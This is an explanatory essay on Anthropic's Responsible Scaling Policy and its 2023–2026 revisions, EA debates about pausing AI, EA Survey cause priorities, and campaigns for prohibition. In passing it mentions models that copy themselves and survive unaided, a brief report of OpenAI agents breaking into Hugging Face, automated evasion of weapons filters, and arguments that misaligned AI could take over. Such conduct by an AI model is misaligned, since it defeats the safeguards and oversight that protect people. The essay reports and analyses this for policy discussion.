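On 19 September 2023, three days after the Forum's pause debate opened, Anthropic published a policy that seemed to offer both sides something. The company would keep building stronger models but would stop if tests showed a danger it could not contain. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, which brought the news to the EA Forum, began with "Yay Anthropic for making good commitments". Anthropic had withdrawn the promise to stop by the time it announced, three years later, that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in the policy.

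### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has four parts: a dangerous capability, a way to test for it, the safeguards that a model with that capability needs, and a promise to stop if those safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, defines its threshold for chemical and biological weapons as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Under the first version of the policy, staff checked for this with tests chosen in advance. From October 2024, they had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below the threshold.

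If they could not, the model needed a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Programs called classifiers screen requests and answers for weapons content, outsiders earn rewards for finding ways around them, and security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Finally, Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures, according to a passage from the original policy reproduced in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

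Anthropic (2026) reported activating its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its newest models was low. The protections were ready, so it did not have to stop.

### "We're Not Ready"

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of RSPs. That October, his *We're Not Ready* (2023) explained how he could promote them and still want AI development to stop. He disclosed at the top that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

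Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something like it, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and without changing their approach much. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, which would be too soon to prepare for it. Good enough security could take years to build, and nobody could predict when breakthroughs in alignment would come.

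In 2016 he had thought regulation would probably be unhelpful, but he now wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". Existing models had become capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, which weakened the case for building stronger ones first. He also could no longer rule out that a modest increase in scale, or a better way of using an existing model, would produce something catastrophic. Even a slightly larger model therefore added to the risk, since thieves might release its weights and others could keep improving it.

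His ideal pause would be global and would cover general improvements in AI, new algorithms, and production of the hardware most useful for large training runs. Governments would lift it once it was clear how to advance AI by some amount at negligible risk, then reimpose it before the next step. He thought this process might take decades or more.

He feared ending up with the kind of partial pause that Belrose had warned about in the Forum debate, so he did not campaign for this. He offered tentative judgements on two examples. A moratorium in American law would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put a limit on the risk, even if enforcement was weak at first and chip production continued. A pause by executive order that the next administration would probably overturn would be bad. Neither version restricts hardware and both start with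 patchy enforcement, so they differ mainly in whether the political support would last.

Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagreed about the danger could all accept them. Someone who finds catastrophe far-fetched loses little by promising to stop if a model can help build a bioweapon, and people who think alignment research needs stronger models can keep building them. Once both groups agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about which ones. Companies could also try out rules for governments to improve on. Karnofsky wrote that RSPs alone were not enough, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

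Some readers thought Karnofsky underrated the public. One argued that ordinary people could stigmatise AGI research without waiting for a law. Another doubted that voters would back a ten-year halt to hardware, which might effectively dismantle the chip company Nvidia. A third agreed with Karnofsky so closely that they wondered how much his finances explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause. His financial interest gave him a reason to favour a policy that let Anthropic keep building, but not to announce that the world should stop.

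Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. His *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) made the bolder claim that an RSP was itself a pause, with stated conditions for starting and ending it. He welcomed campaigns for a pause but complained that they lacked a coherent policy, and he considered good RSPs a necessary first step.

### The dispute over candour

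That autumn Connor Leahy and Gabe, two EA-adjacent campaigners for a halt, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. In discussions of a moratorium, investors, politicians and safety researchers had repeatedly told them that stopping would be best but was infeasible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose influence over what was feasible. So these people promoted RSPs and kept quiet about wanting to stop.

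Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even when every sentence was true, because it predictably left listeners with a false belief. They argued that it also helped make a halt infeasible. When people kept telling them they were in a minority, Leahy and Gabe blamed everyone who privately agreed with them. They complained that Dario Amodei had used RSPs to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They called Paul Christiano, whose work RSPs drew on, "the loudest silence".

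The most popular reply was that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is what might pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI companies really believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, the accusation would lead people to suspect deceit where there was only honest disagreement. A reader from animal advocacy thought no social movement would have got far without compromise.

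One commenter, who did not fully share Leahy and Gabe's position, gave a stronger example than theirs. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman responded on that subject. When pressed to name his worst fear, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission.

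The minimum-wage reply justifies proposing a second choice, but not understating one's fears when asked about them directly. Karnofsky's essay meets this higher standard of candor. He stated both what he wanted and what he was prepared to work for, and said he was writing partly so that nobody would mistake his silence for opposition to a pause.

### Could a company bind itself?

Critics also objected that a company that writes its own conditions can decide whether it has met them and change them later. In the 2023 discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant called Anthropic's policy an "IOU on the most important questions", because the company had not yet worked out what its most dangerous future models would require. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post pointed out that Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave the company a large incentive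 to find that a model had not reached the next level.

Hubinger later replied that Anthropic had since specified its next thresholds and had tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release. The changelog in Anthropic's policy shows that the company filled some of the gaps but loosened other parts of the policy.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first version, including the promise to pause. |
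| October 2024 | It keeps the promise, adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and tests every six months instead of every three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now leads to more tests, where before it triggered stronger safeguards. |
| March 2025 | It splits the research threshold in two. It drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reach the level below. |
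| May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, in the same month that it activates ASL-3. |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and removes the general promise to pause. |
| April 2026 | It adds that it may consider pausing even where its remaining commitments do not require it. |
| July 2026 | It revises the research threshold again, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". |

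### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. First, its tests had not produced the clear warning it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. Second, governments had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the next levels. The research institute RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

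Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, was blunter about the third reason. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect was much the same. He did not think Anthropic should do that alone. Anthropic changed the policy shortly before it would have required the kind of halt it was written to require.

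According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Besides this familiar argument, Anthropic said that a careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument depends on how a careful developer affects its rivals' risk. Suppose three careless developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 1% chance. The total risk is 15.1%, and it falls only to 14.3% if the careful developer stops. Staying in the race makes the world safer only if it cuts each rival's risk from 5% to below about 4.7%, for example because the careful developer invents safeguards that they copy. If its presence instead makes them hurry and raises their risk at all, stopping is safer. One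 reader of Karnofsky's post added that a careful developer may become less cautious, raising its own risk above 1%, if it drops its restraints to keep up with a careless rival.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. When several companies are close together and their safety is uncertain, it has not promised to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

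### Whether this broke a promise

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like a sailor tied to the mast. Another thought people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had expressly warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and asked who exactly had promised what.

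He also pointed out that METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. But a company that used the clause was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and to answer for the decision to proceed. Karnofsky now thought that language was too strong, because the evidence of danger had turned out to be so ambiguous. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the higher thresholds, and so avoided having to make that declaration.

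In 2023 Hubinger had insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". A critic now told him that the only condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and that this had never been in the text. Hubinger answered that his case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. He said this now looked extremely unlikely, so people should put less weight on his case.

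*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong discussion, quotes Yudkowsky asking people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader asked where he had said so in advance.

The critic who remembered the employees' assurances also objected to the lost time, estimating that about 60% of the safety field's talent and money had gone into tests and conditional commitments when it could have gone into asking governments directly for a slowdown. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought the case against campaigning for an immediate pause had grown even stronger, because there was far less political will than he had hoped for.

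Karnofsky believed that without the policy, Anthropic would never have made its models as hard to trick into helping with biological weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish such plans. Karnofsky concluded that a company's promises work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable.

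Anthropic now relies on public goals of that kind and grades itself on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as all its outside testers combined.

### The threshold of November 2026

Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, which it defines as two years' normal progress in one. In its example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, through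 three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

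Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions the company filed before going public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It did not publish the forecasts, so outsiders cannot check them.

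Under the policy as it then stood, this called for more security research, comprehensive records of how Anthropic develops its AI, closer study of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. It did not call for a halt, though the 2025 version probably would have. That version's higher research threshold also concerned a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Staff understood it to require security against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build in time without a pause or something close to it. A company facing that consequence might have read the same evidence differently, as estimates as close as 1.97 and 2 would have allowed.

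The main weakness of conditions that a company sets for itself is that the company can drop them when they become too demanding. Anthropic kept to its conditions when the safeguards were practical to build, but removed the promise to halt when keeping it looked likely to mean stopping for years. Karnofsky wrote in his 2026 post that he did not believe a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own.

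Yet Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, in an essay that otherwise called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work, and would wait 14 days before using any new model that advanced the frontier to help develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had caused it. Neither article reports him connecting the delay with the threshold that Anthropic had met twenty days earlier.

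Stopping for six weeks is a real concession because, as Amodei wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors still pushed the shares up by about 7% that morning. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop at a published threshold until the required safeguards were in place. This time its leaders chose when to stop and for how long, and in January they will decide for themselves whether the next model is secure and well enough aligned to train.

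## How stated priorities moved, 2015 to 2026

A few dozen writers produced most of the arguments about pauses and company promises. The best evidence of what other effective altruists think is the EA Survey, in which respondents have said since 2014 which causes matter most. Over the next decade, AI risk rose from a minority interest to a tie with global poverty. But the survey has no question about what work on a cause should achieve, so someone who calls AI risk the top priority may want to ban superintelligence or to help a careful company build it first.

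### Who answers, and what the survey asks

Volunteers from .impact, a group later renamed Rethink Charity, ran the early surveys. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of the group and is funded by EA donors, now runs the surveys.

The organisers recruit survey respondents where effective altruists gather. In 2015 they first posted the survey only in the movement's Facebook group and asked members not to share it, according to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*. This let them compare a group from a known source with everyone who answered later. They advertised the latest survey openly on the EA Forum, in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, and 2,078 people took part, roughly 40% fewer than in 2022. About 69% were men and 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

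The 2022 survey asked "how much you think each of these causes should be prioritized by EAs", as Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*. Respondents chose one of five answers for each cause: no resources, some resources, significant resources, near-top priority or top priority. The organisers have used this scale since 2015, with small wording changes after 2017. The 2014 survey offered only two answers.

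The list of causes has changed more. Until 2017 it had one entry for AI and one for all other risks to the far future. In 2018 the organisers split the second entry into biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. They also told people to choose a single top priority but let them tick several, and 16% ticked more than one, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*.

Which cause came first in the 2019 EA Survey depended on how finely the survey divided the causes. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that global poverty was the most popular in a longer list of specific causes. But when the same people had to choose one of five broad areas, 41% chose the long-term future and existential risk, more than chose poverty.

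### From a clear lead to a tie

Poverty was effective altruists' top priority by a wide margin in 2015. Many still doubted that AI should be one of the movement's causes at all, and about 16% wanted the movement to spend nothing on it. By 2017 that share had fallen to about 6%, as McCormick (2017) found in *EA Survey 2017 Series: Cause Area Preferences*.

Julie Pedersen and David Moss, who analysed the 2024 survey, divide the decade into phases, which Ballan summarises in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Poverty led at first. Ratings of most other causes rose until about 2020, while poverty's average rating fell steadily from 2015 and other causes caught up. Ratings then diverged, and from 2022 only AI risk and animal welfare gained.

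The table shows how many respondents called each cause the top priority ("top"), or the top or a near-top priority ("high"). Some results were published only as ranges or rankings.

| Survey | Answers | AI risk | Global poverty | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,352 | top: at most 9% | top: 37% | top: at most 9% |
| 2017 | about 1,470 | top: 16%; high: about 45% | top: 41% | high: 35% of men, 47% of women |
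| 2018 | 2,455 | high: 31–48% | high: 65% | high: 31–48% |
| 2019 | 2,033 | high: 44–49% | high: 62% | high: 34–49% |
| 2022 | about 3,000 | roughly level with poverty | roughly level with AI risk | outside the top three |
| 2024 | about 1,850 | top: 35%; high: about 70% | top: 30%; high: about 70% | top: 21%; high: about 55% |

Pedersen and Moss suggest that Covid, the war in Ukraine and a peak in EA funding helped produce the high ratings of 2020, and that the loss of funding after FTX's collapse helped lower them. The dates fit this explanation badly, because Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022 and FTX failed in November 2022, just as that year's survey was starting. Elsey and Moss also found that ratings of nuclear security rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, whereas the later analysis shows them falling from 2020. The rise of AI risk is much better established, because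 it continued through several surveys and changes to the list.

Some of that rise came from people changing their minds. In *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who had answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 dropped it, a net gain of 29. Poverty gained 9 people and lost 17. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from poverty and 54% towards the long-term future.

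If people left the movement because it paid too much attention to AI, AI's average rating would also rise, even if nobody changed their mind. The 184 respondents exclude anyone who quit for that reason, because a survey can follow only those who keep answering it. In 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement. In a later Rethink Priorities survey, 16% of those dissatisfied with the community complained of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

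Concern about AI grew even though support for longtermism did not. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen slightly, while the rating for AI risk had risen. More people may have come to see AI as a danger to those alive now. Still, people who rated AI risk highly were more likely to hold longtermist views, and they wanted a much larger share of resources to go to longtermist causes. The finding about resources is ambiguous because the survey's category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", which could also appeal to someone who fears a catastrophe in 2030.

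The ratings stop in 2024. One reader urged the organisers to publish quickly because the results would be partly out of date within three to six months. The respondents answered before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the survey cannot show how either event affected opinion.

### The most engaged care more about AI

How involved people are in the movement predicts their priorities better than age, gender or anything else the survey measures. Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale, and the description of the highest level mentions leading an EA group or working at an EA organisation. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to causes that help people now. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

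The gap between highly engaged respondents and the rest matters because the survey probably overrepresents the highly engaged. In the 2024 survey, respondents on average wanted the movement to give 35.0% of its resources to longtermist causes and 36.6% to people alive now. (The published averages for all causes add up to about 106%, so they are approximate.) Highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% for longtermist causes and 29.6% for people alive now, while the rest wanted 29.7% and 45.8%. These figures imply that about 58% of the sample was highly engaged.

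Suppose they are only 20% of all effective altruists. The averages would then be

longtermist causes: 0.2 × 38.9 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 31.5%

people alive now: 0.2 × 29.6 + 0.8 × 45.8 = 42.6%

The near tie would become an eleven-point lead for people alive now. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the survey can't show which cause the movement as a whole puts first. It is better evidence of the priorities of the people who run the movement's organisations and groups.

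Engagement may also change what people believe. In 2019, respondents who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future than otherwise similar people, and members of LessWrong were about 20 points more likely. But people already worried about AI have more reason to seek out the coaching or join LessWrong. The statistical model used for these estimates explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

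### What leaders want

In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who run the movement's central organisations. They had thirty minutes to answer, and some said they might have answered differently with more time. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* reports the results, which can be compared with a survey of about 600 members of the movement from the previous winter and with an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, of actual spending in 2019.

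| Share of resources | AI risk | Global health | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated actual spending, 2019 | 10% | 44% | 13% |
| Members' preference, winter 2023–24 | 23.2% | 29.7% | 18.7% |
| Leaders' preference, 2024 | 26.8% | 15.7% | 14.7% |

On average, members and leaders wanted similar shares for AI, each more than twice what it had received in 2019. They disagreed most over global health, to which leaders would have given about half as much as members. Individual leaders' answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. In a group of 25, one person moving from one end of that range to the other would shift the average by 1.6 percentage points.

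Leaders supported AI work but leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas. Support for doing so had dropped by more than one point on a seven-point scale since 2023, although the organisers had invited different people, many for their knowledge of branding and funding. The leaders agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism. They also wanted leading universities to have separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism.

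### A survey that found the opposite

In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and found, to its surprise, that they considered global health and animal welfare more promising than work on AI risk. Respondents overestimated how keen other effective altruists were on AI risk work, predicting an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale when the actual average was 3.84. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed.

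Moss objected that Rethink Priorities had found the opposite in much larger samples. AI risk and biosecurity came first among more than 500 employees of EA organisations and among 800 people working directly on the movement's causes. He also questioned the word "promising". A respondent can call every cause promising, or use the word for a small field with room to grow, but people asked about resources have to choose between causes. AE Studio agreed that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide to action but maintained that its own were a sign of real division.

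AE Studio's sampling method may explain much of the difference. It wanted people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, but it sent anyone doing technical alignment research to a separate survey, which removed many of the people most likely to put AI first. AE Studio also recruited through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response, which may have attracted people with a favourite charity in need of money.

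Its findings about expectations are harder to dismiss, because each respondent was guessing about the community as a whole. If effective altruists overestimate one another's enthusiasm for AI, those who doubt its importance may keep quiet because they think they are alone.

### Organisations move further than members

80,000 Hours made the clearest institutional change. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI might come by 2030 and that too few people were preparing for it. It kept its older material on other problems online but set a higher standard for producing anything new on them. Effective altruists who worked on poverty or animals worried that newcomers would lose their main source of career advice on those causes. The change could also affect later surveys, since in 2019 people who had come to the movement through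 80,000 Hours were already much more likely than others to prioritise AI.

Open Philanthropy moved more gradually. By mid-2023 it had given roughly $336 million to AI safety, about 12% of all its grants, according to researcher Stephen McAleese. Its 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI made up nearly a tenth of that $336 million. In 2024 it planned to double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, and in early 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. Most of the movement's money still went to global health, so its budgets changed more slowly than its stated priorities.

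In an October 2025 essay on effective altruism in the age of AGI, William MacAskill proposed a larger change of purpose. He argued that the movement should work on the whole transition to a post-AGI society while continuing with its older causes. Besides preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, he wanted people to study how a small group might use AI to seize power, whether digital minds can suffer, what character companies should give their models, and who should control resources in space. The alternatives he saw were for effective altruism to fade away as AI safety outgrew it, or to return to its original causes.

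One objection to MacAskill's proposal is that the movement would lose people who joined for other reasons. When Elsey and Moss asked whether people would still have got involved if the movement had done little on the causes that first interested them, 57% thought it at least probable, but almost a third thought it more likely that they would not. Another objection, from people who want to prohibit AGI, is that planning for the society that comes after it can make its arrival seem inevitable. The proposal does not require anyone to want AGI built, and preparing for something likely is sensible even for people trying to prevent it. But researchers who study how space should be governed have less time to work on a treaty prohibiting AGI.

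AI safety leaders soon showed interest in much of his list. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security let its organisers publish their questionnaire answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* found that 43 of them wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take power. Respondents also favoured more work on making the future better, beyond ensuring survival. On average, they slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing AI itself from taking over, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

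A critic on the Forum called this an echo chamber. He argued that the organisers had invited people from one intellectual circle and given them widely read memos about human takeovers before asking their views. He estimated that the circle represented about 30% of thinking in the field. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for many of those memos themselves and that some had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter asked whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from groups such as PauseAI and MIRI. If those groups were missing, the results would be least reliable on whether to build AGI at all.

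### Asking whether to build it

The summit's respondents gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and they expected AGI around 2033. The fields they most often said needed significantly more resources were advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research. These choices suggest that many leaders now think political work is what the field most lacks. Neither the choices nor the risk estimates show whether respondents wanted AI development to stop, because advocacy can mean campaigning for a ban or for better safety tests. One respondent wanted the organisers to list a slowdown, pause or moratorium as a separate category, and would have given it "much more".

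*Which Side of the AI Safety Community Are You In?*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the two sides of this division Camp A and Camp B. Camp A tends to support voluntary commitments and self-regulation by companies, while Camp B tends to want binding standards, like those for medicines, that full superintelligence would have to meet before anyone could build it. Both camps can rate AI risk as the top priority, so the rise in the table above could have come from either.

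AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers a more direct question, though many of them may not be effective altruists. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." A reader pointed out that the statement combined two policies, and that someone could want slower progress but oppose a pause. AE Studio answered that it had wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. The responses show fairly clearly that most did not. About 55% of researchers who had published a paper agreed with the statement, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

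No large survey appears to have asked effective altruists whether they support a pause or a ban. The closest substitute is *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal vote on the EA Forum. It was a response to people on each side of the argument about AI accusing effective altruists of being on the other. Only 39 people voted, placing themselves on a scale of 21 positions from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI.

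| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Speed up AI at a safer American company | 5% |

Fifteen of the 39 voters wanted to stop immediately or never build AGI, and two wanted to speed AI up. Even if the voters had been a random sample, the true share for stopping could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 54%. They were not a random sample, since people with strong views are more likely to vote. People who favoured several policies, such as legal liability now and a pause after a disaster, also had to choose a single point on the scale. The poll is therefore very weak evidence for the size of any group, though it gives no support to the idea that most effective altruists want AI to go faster.

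Twenty-seven people answered a second question, about what individuals may do. Between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, depending on how one counts votes that fell between two positions. About half of those accepted work on making AI more capable, and the other half accepted only safety work. Roughly a quarter of all voters objected even to investing in AI companies. The author noted that people seemed more tolerant of personal choices that speed up AI than of policies that do, but the wording may explain the difference, because the first question was about which policy would be best and the second was only about what is permissible.

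## 2024 to mid-2026: campaigns for prohibition and the movement's response

At the start of 2024, people who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence had a slogan, some open letters and a few small protests. Over the next two and a half years they added lobbyists, a popular book, a public demand for prohibition and a draft treaty. Many effective altruists shared their fears, but most effective altruist funding for AI went to other work.

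### MIRI turns to politics

For most of its history, MIRI had tried to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. In January 2024, it announced that it would concentrate on persuading governments to stop anyone from building one until people understood the technology far better.

MIRI had lost hope in research and become slightly more hopeful about politics. By its own account, the line of research it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by 2020, and it now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. The public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a worldwide halt was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still considered its political work "very unlikely to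 save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent, and said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought people should first make humans more intelligent, for example by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, chip controls and procedures that would let them impose a halt later.

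Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the announcement. She thought MIRI's strength was research, and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. On the EA Forum, one reader asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. Another thought MIRI had given up hope too early, because by their count only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had likewise searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they did not need it. That is a good reason to keep funding unusual research, but MIRI's claim was about whether research would succeed in time. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years,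 and nobody could be sure of a breakthrough by then.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new aim as agreements between governments to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. The following month, MIRI explained why it would ask for this bluntly, though it left protests to others. Advisers had urged it to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. MIRI replied that plenty of organisations already did that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". It also expected ordinary political bargaining to produce laws too weak to matter.

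### Protesters and lobbyists

PauseAI, an international campaign group, organised the protests. In 2026, it described its demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. It argued that a crisis might suddenly make politicians willing to act, and that an organisation able to use that opportunity had to exist beforehand.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which is a separate legal body because it lobbies. It organised emails urging delegates at an American AI safety conference to support a global treaty, and worked with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worry about digital copies of themselves. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an EA Forum post about the group's conference, describes lobbying training, meetings with politicians and a protest. Its author had expected to disagree with the campaigners more, and left more inclined to support them.

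ControlAI, a campaign group, worked more quietly, mainly through legislators. It advertises to the public, sends unsolicited emails to politicians, and explains the risk of extinction to those who reply. Alfour (2026) reported in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation.

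Experts had told Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, that politicians would not listen to talk of superintelligence or extinction, and that he should discuss "current issues" instead. He thought the obstacle was that most politicians had never heard the argument, so nobody yet knew whether it would persuade them. In his view, organisations in the field that worried about looking respectable were withholding information that might persuade politicians.

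The British figures are good evidence that politicians will listen but weaker evidence that they will act, because those who accept a briefing may already be sympathetic, and signing a campaign statement is much easier than voting for a law that an industry opposes.

### The book and the statement

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. They reasoned that developers train an AI until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals directly, and so don't know what goals it has learned. The first system able to overpower humanity would then leave no chance to correct a mistake.

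MacAskill found the book and its arguments disappointing, as Olvera noted a year later. He criticised its comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but did not stop them from inventing contraception. MacAskill pointed out that developers can do things evolution could not, such as testing an AI in situations chosen to expose bad behaviour. He also thought the book assumed a sudden jump in capability and treated every failure of alignment as catastrophic. He did not think its proposed ban was a good idea.

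As in Belrose's case against a pause, the most important question is whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Gradual progress would give people more chances to learn. But Yudkowsky and Soares think fixes that worked on weaker systems could still fail on the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, because nobody can safely test that situation in advance.

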